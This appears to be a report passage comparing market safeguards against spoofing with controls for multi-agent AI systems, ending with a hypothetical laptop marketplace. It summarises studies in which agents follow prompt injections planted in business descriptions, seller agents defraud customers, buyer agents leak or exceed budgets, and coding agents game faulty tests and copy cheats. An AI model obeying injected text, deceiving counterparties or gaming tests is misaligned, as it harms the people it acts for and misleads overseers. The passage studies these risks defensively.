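Suppose one of a firm's programs is first in the queue to buy 300 shares at $10.00, and other traders are bidding for another 300 at the same price. Another of the firm's programs now tries to sell 500 shares at $10.00.

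- If the exchange cancels the new order, the firm sells nothing and keeps its bid.
- If it cancels the old order, the firm loses its bid and sells 300 shares to the other traders. The remaining 200 wait as an offer.
- If it reduces both orders by 300, the bid disappears and the firm sells 200 shares to the other traders.

All three choices prevent the self-match, but cancelling the old order could help a spoofer. The spoofer's genuine sell order would automatically remove its false bid and then trade with the honest bids behind it. Cancelling the new order avoids this, but may stop an honest firm from selling when it urgently needs to.

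Blocking self-matches necessarily prevents a trader from trading with itself, as it did for the language-model market makers in *TradeGauntlet*, but only when the exchange knows that both orders come from the same trader. Colluding traders, or one person using a relative's account, can still create false volume. The rule also doesn't stop false bids that never trade.

### When manipulation moves to another market

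If only one exchange changes its rules, spoofers may move to another. Williams and Skrzypacz extend their model to two assets whose values are related. A trader who wants to buy one asset can place and cancel a sell order for the other. The market maker lowers its price for both, and the trader buys at the lower price without placing a false order in the market where it buys.

False orders on one exchange could therefore distort prices on another, even if the second exchange hides its own order totals. This works better when the assets traded on the two exchanges are closely related. The E-mini and SPY would be obvious candidates for this kind of manipulation because both follow the S&P 500.

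Most assets are less closely related than these two, so a false order usually has less effect across markets than within one. This makes cross-market spoofing less tempting and cheaper to deter. Williams and Skrzypacz conclude that a regulator with ample resources should monitor across markets just enough to eliminate cross-market spoofing, and spend the rest monitoring each market separately. A regulator with very little to spend should devote a fixed proportion of its budget to cross-market monitoring, with a larger proportion when the assets are more closely related.

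## Judging which lessons apply to other AI agents

AI agents also negotiate prices, buy goods, exchange messages and write code, often with agents that work for someone else. The argument for giving them the safeguards that markets use has three premises:

1. Agents outside trading can deceive and exploit one another, or set off cascades.
2. Some market safeguards reduce this kind of harm.
3. Those safeguards depend on features of markets that other systems of agents also have.

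Even in markets, the safeguards have a mixed record. Automatic limits can stop a runaway program, but the best studies of trading pauses have conflicting results, and nobody has shown that charging for messages reduces spoofing. Outside trading, most evidence on how agents treat one another is recent and comes from simulations.

### False claims in a simulated marketplace

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which some agents shopped on behalf of customers and others sold on behalf of restaurants or contractors. The customers' agents could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay.

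To test manipulation, the researchers put false text in a business's description. Some versions claimed awards or invented satisfied customers, and one warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, planting text that the agent may mistake for instructions from its owner.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the strongest prompt injection sometimes worked on Gemini. Prompt injection often got GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest business. These models are all at least a year old, so the results are better evidence of how much models can differ than of how current ones behave.

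A false description also carries less risk than a false order. A spoofer's bid might be filled, but a restaurant that falsely claims an award hasn't committed itself to anything. *Loyal Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an agent could proceed with an investment, decline it or refer it to the compliance department. The agent proceeded, and the only reason it gave was that few allocations remained, which the other side had made up.

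Sellers in the Microsoft marketplace could also gain an advantage without lying. Every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60 to 100% of the time. GPT-4.1, which had the weakest preference, chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. A business could therefore profit more from replying quickly than from lowering its price, much as the fastest trader profits from out-of-date quotes. Making agents wait for several offers before choosing might reduce the value of speed, as batch auctions do, but the experiments did not test this.

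When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers benefited 65% less with Claude Sonnet 4 and 44% less with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, but only 4% less with GPT-4o. A dishonest seller might be able to exploit this by registering many irrelevant businesses, which would resemble quote stuffing.

### Unequal negotiators

Owners can also lose money because the other side has a better agent. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over electronics, vehicles and property. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget.

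The researchers compared 39 deals that every pairing they examined had completed. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, played both roles, the buyer got an average of 6.1% off the retail price. The average payment rose by 1 to 2% when a weaker model replaced the buyer and fell by 7 to 14% when one replaced the seller, with GPT-3.5 doing worst as the seller. The average payment was over $1.4 million, so a few expensive properties probably determined much of this result.

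A price cut of that size can remove most of a seller's profit. Suppose an item retails for $100 and cost the seller $80. The seller would make $13.90 at the 6.1% discount and $2.60 at 17.4%, the average discount GPT-3.5 gave.

When asked, some buyers' agents told the seller their budget, despite instructions not to reveal it unless necessary. The seller then aimed for that figure and, without needing to lie, got the buyer to pay more than the retail price in some deals.

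Agents also exceeded their budgets: Qwen2.5-7B in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, and the more capable o3 in 2.7%. Ordinary code that rejects any payment above the budget would prevent all of these violations, just as a pre-trade limit rejects an oversized order. But it would not stop an agent from overpaying within its budget. Buyers with the largest budgets got discounts almost nine percentage points smaller than buyers with the smallest budgets did. Some of that gap is automatic, because a buyer with a small budget can only complete cheap deals.

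### Sellers whose customers cannot check the work

A customer often can't tell whether a mechanic or a financial adviser did what was needed. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) recreated this situation with four GPT-5.1 agents selling a service and four buying it.

Each customer is equally likely to have a small or a big problem, and only the seller can tell which it is. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer. Customers who stay out of the market receive 1.6. Sellers earn most by giving the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one.

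When the sellers had no instructions about their goals and met customers only once, they always planned to do that. They charged about 8 for the expensive treatment, so customers would have lost about 3 on average (0.5 × 10 − 8 = −3), and all of them stayed away.

When the same agents played 16 rounds, competition lowered prices and most customers came back, but the fraud continued. The table shows how often sellers gave the cheap treatment to customers with big problems. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter.

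| Rules of the market | People | GPT-5.1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 99.8% |
| Customers can recognise sellers from earlier rounds | 64% | 87% |
| Sellers must charge for the treatment they give | 53% | 100% |
| Both | 36% | 99% |

Together, the two rules halved this kind of fraud among people but hardly changed it among agents. A reputation system works only if someone acts on the reputations, but the customers' agents looked mostly at prices and did little to punish dishonest sellers.

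Two other changes had much larger effects. Telling sellers to care only about fairness cut this fraud to 2% in the market with no rules. Requiring sellers to solve the customer's problem eliminated it, though they still overcharged. Sellers in the simulation could not break that requirement, whereas under a real liability rule someone would first have to prove that the treatment was inadequate.

Erlei and Meub also compare how much total income each market produced, but those comparisons are unreliable. If every seller gives the cheap treatment, a trade creates 8 when the problem is small and loses 2 when it is big, or 3 on average. The reported income works out to about 4.3 per trade in the market with no rules and 2.0 in the market where sellers had to charge for the treatment they gave. In both markets, sellers cheated almost every customer with a big problem, so chance differences in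 how many customers had big problems may explain much of the gap.

The fraud rates may also overstate how often a deployed agent would commit fraud, because the instructions told sellers to find a strategy for playing a game and reminded them that they had no legal obligation to solve anyone's problem.

### Cheating that spreads without anyone planning it

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied something closer to a cascade. Agents received programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code always failed. They were told not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

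Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then let agents read a shared record of their teammates' code, labeled to show whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents who saw only honest work, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw a cheat the check had accepted.

One explanation is that agents read the label as permission. After reading a single sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated, even though they worked alone and had seen no other agent cheat. Without the sentence and with an empty record, 4 of 68 did. But agents can also learn from the record a method that works when every honest solution has failed. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated.

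Vaid also connected agents in 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

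The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so this result doesn't mean all Claude models are safe.

The agents that cheated weren't trying to mislead their teammates and didn't benefit from being copied, so this was a cascade rather than manipulation. An attacker who wanted bad code in a shared project could presumably start such a cascade by planting a cheat that the automatic check accepts.

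### Six features that market safeguards need

These experiments are evidence that agents outside trading can harm one another. Whether a market safeguard would help there depends on what that safeguard requires. The table compares a market with three other kinds of work, assuming typical arrangements, many of which an operator could improve.

| Feature of a market | Buying through one marketplace | Negotiating or messaging directly | Writing code for a shared project | What depends on it |
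|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared number that signals trouble | For standard goods | No | Test results, if agents can't game them | Circuit breakers |
| One place every action passes | For payments, but not all messages | No | For changes to the shared code | Pauses, limits, kill switches |
| Registered participants | If the operator checks owners | Rarely | Usually accounts, not always owners | Liability, kill switches |
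| Actions with a fixed form | Offers and payments | No | Submissions, but not their content | Detection, limits |
| Complete records | Of activity on the marketplace | Each side keeps its own | Of submitted code | Detection, liability |
| Actions that someone can cancel | Often, before delivery | Not once the other side has read a message | Yes, but others may already have copied the code | Repair after a failure |

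Everyone can see from a share's price that something is wrong, even if they can't tell what. Many negotiations have no such number, because no two deals are alike. Software projects have the percentage of tests passed, but cheating raises it. In Vaid's experiments, a pause triggered by falling test scores would have missed the problem entirely.

Orders have to pass through an exchange's systems, so the exchange can reject them. In Bansal and colleagues' marketplace, a central server likewise handled every search, message, offer and payment. In Li and colleagues' simulated cryptocurrency exchange, by contrast, agents generated 6,037 messages over eight sessions, and none went through the safeguard. Real agents could also continue a conversation by email or in another marketplace.

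Whether a system has registered participants depends on who runs it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. In the simplest, one organisation controls every agent and can stop any of them. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules. In the third, agents operate on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. A single operator could build most of the features in the table for its own agents, and several organisations could agree to build them for a shared marketplace. An organisation that sends an agent onto the open internet can't build those features alone.

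A trading order consists of a few fields, such as price and quantity, so a detector can calculate whether it was unusually large or short-lived. A selling agent can word the claim "only three left" in many ways, and the claim is sometimes true. Language models can read such claims, but judging whether one is false usually takes information from outside the conversation, such as the seller's actual stock.

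Records are often less complete than they seem. Even in the exchange that Li and colleagues built for research, the saved logs did not show whether a message had reached its recipient or which request had changed someone's balance. When agents belong to different companies, each company may have only its own half of the conversation.

Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades after the Flash Crash. A marketplace can also refund a payment, but it can't undo the disclosure of a buyer's budget by its agent. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had overturned a cheat's acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. Timing also mattered for warnings. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Vaid therefore recommends checking work with hidden tests before accepting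 it.

### Proposals that borrow from markets

The most detailed proposal, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), suggests circuit breakers for a future economy of AI agents. Possible triggers include a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, and agents creating new tools unusually fast.

The system would respond in stages. It might first charge particular agents more or limit how often they can act, and in the worst case it would pause all non-essential activity. Activity would resume fully once someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

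A staged response is more flexible than the pauses on exchanges, and it might avoid stopping everyone because of one agent. But the proposal doesn't specify thresholds, which activity is essential, who decides that, or how long a pause can last. Knight Capital's staff spent most of 45 minutes looking for a fault, and a problem involving agents from 50 companies could take much longer to understand. As with rate limits, any slowdown would also need an exception for corrections and withdrawals.

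Tomašev and colleagues also propose tying the identity of each agent, and of any agents it creates, to a legal owner. An agent would have to deposit a bond before taking on important tasks, and would lose it if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. Setting this money aside in advance partly addresses the problem of firms that can't pay for the damage they cause.

The right size for the bond is difficult to set. Suppose a lie earns an agent's owner $1,000 and the overseer catches one lie in 20. A $10,000 bond would cost a liar $500 per lie on average, so lying would still be profitable. The bond would have to exceed $20,000, which many honest small businesses couldn't afford to leave on deposit. They could also lose it if the overseer made a mistake.

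In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) compare agent economies with high-frequency trading. They expect personal AI assistants to bargain faster and faster for their users, which they call high-frequency negotiation. They suggest partly separating the agents' economy from the human one, perhaps with a special currency, to keep a crash among agents from spreading.

Researchers who argue for separating the AI agent economy from the human economy describe the Flash Crash as a collapse that trading algorithms are thought to have triggered. The evidence suggests that fast traders amplified the fall but did not start it. The argument for separation still holds, because amplified shocks can spread too. But the researchers acknowledge that a completely separate agent economy would be useless, and that no single participant controls how separate it is. A designer would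 have to decide how much money can cross the boundary, and what happens to half-finished purchases when the boundary closes.

Reid and colleagues focus on who is able to act. Overall, they conclude that as agents cross organisational boundaries, the available controls move from the organisation that deployed the agents to shared agreements and public infrastructure. They do not recommend policies or directly analyse agents that deal with each other on behalf of two consumers, such as two people's assistants haggling over a used car.

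In *Useful Is Not Governable*, the newsletter writer meelod draws a more modest lesson from finance, which is that fast automated systems need working controls before they fail. Meelod thinks AI does not need a literal circuit breaker. Knight Capital's missing position limit supports the lesson, but designers would still have to work out which controls to build.

### Can market safeguards be adapted?

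One argument for adapting market safeguards is that exchanges had to create the features in the table. Individual American shares had no trading pause that covered every exchange until after the Flash Crash, and exchanges had to write rules requiring traders to identify themselves. A company that opens a marketplace for agents can write similar rules from the beginning. Tomašev and colleagues add that a network of agents may be easier to govern than one very capable system, because overseers can regulate what passes between the agents without understanding how each one thinks.

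This argument is weaker when agents communicate in open-ended language. A rule can require every payment to go through a checkpoint, but agents can still arrange a fraud in ordinary sentences beforehand. The second objection is that agents can use many places at once. An exchange can make traders follow its rules because they want access to its buyers and sellers. If two agents can finish a deal by email just as easily, a marketplace has much less power over them. Financial markets have a version of this problem too, since spoofers can place false orders on one exchange to influence prices on another.

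Erlei and Meub go further and conclude that markets for AI agents need fundamentally different designs from those that work for people. The fraud rates they report support this conclusion for reputation, which relies on customers reacting as people would, but not for a rule that code enforces on every agent, such as a spending limit.

The objections therefore matter more for some safeguards than for others. Spending limits and kill switches work without anyone understanding what the agents are saying, so they should transfer well to any system where payments or actions pass through a checkpoint. Detecting deception does require understanding the conversation, which gets harder as less of it follows a fixed format. Pauses fall in between, because a central system can easily stop activity, but choosing a sensible trigger may not be easy.

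### Example: a marketplace for purchasing agents

Suppose 200 companies use AI agents to buy laptops from 30 suppliers through one marketplace. A buyer's agent posts a request stating how many laptops its company wants, and suppliers' agents reply with offers. Everyone can see the open requests, and any two agents can exchange messages.

The closest equivalent to a false order is a request that the sender intends to withdraw. For example, a supplier with 400 laptops to sell could secretly control five buyer accounts and use them to request 5,000 laptops. Other buyers' agents would expect a shortage and pay $1,000 per laptop instead of $950. The supplier would sell all 400, earn an extra $20,000 and withdraw the requests.

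The marketplace could make this unprofitable by requiring a deposit of 1% of a request's value, which the requester loses if it withdraws. A request for 5,000 laptops at $950 each would require a deposit of $47,500, more than twice what the scheme earns. A company that honestly changes its mind about 100 laptops would lose $950. The deposit would have to be larger if one false request could influence more sales.

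A supplier could also falsely write that only three laptops are left, which a deposit on requests would not prevent. The marketplace could ask suppliers to enter their stock in a separate field and then block them from selling more than the amount entered until the next day. A supplier that entered three when it had 400 would be unable to sell the other 397 that day. Buyers' agents would have to ignore claims about stock in ordinary messages, and the marketplace would need to test whether they do.

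Choosing a trigger for a pause is harder. The scheme raises the price by about 5%, so a trigger set at 10% would miss it, but one set at 5% might go off whenever buyers chose a better laptop.

The marketplace could instead pause a product when purchases reach three times their usual rate. If buyers arrive independently and make four purchases an hour on average, an hour with 12 or more will occur by chance about once in 1,100 hours. A marketplace with 1,000 such products would therefore pause one of them needlessly almost every hour. A higher threshold for rarely bought products would reduce false pauses but let more real problems through.

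Several parties could stop an agent, each with different reach:

- The company that owns the agent can shut it down, but also needs a separate program to withdraw its open requests and offers.
- The marketplace can block the account and cancel those requests and offers. It can block the supplier's five buyer accounts together only if it knows who owns them.
- A payment company can refuse the agent's payments on every marketplace that uses the same account.

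Stopping an agent does not undo a delivery. If a faulty agent has already bought 10,000 laptops, its owner has the same problem as a trading firm with an unwanted position. Holding payments for a day would give people time to notice the mistake, but it would slow deliveries for everyone.

An order-to-trade limit would cap the number of messages per purchase. An honest buyer's agent that exchanges two messages with each of 20 suppliers and buys once has a ratio of 40 to 1. The dishonest supplier posts five requests, withdraws all five, and makes eight offers, all of which lead to sales. That is 18 messages for eight sales across all its accounts, or a little over 2 to 1. As in share trading, the limit would mainly restrict an honest participant.

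Comparing the quantities requested and bought would work better here. If the marketplace counts each request once, however many suppliers receive it, the honest buyer requests 100 laptops and buys 100, while the supplier's accounts request 5,000 and buy none. A company that requests the same 100 laptops on two marketplaces will also withdraw half of what it requests, so a high share of withdrawn requests would justify a closer look but not an automatic ban.

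A supplier could avoid all of these rules by using the marketplace only to find customers. Its agent could email each buyer to say that stock is running out and offer a small discount for ordering directly. The marketplace would have no record of that message, and only the buyer's agent, or a person checking its purchases, could refuse the deal.
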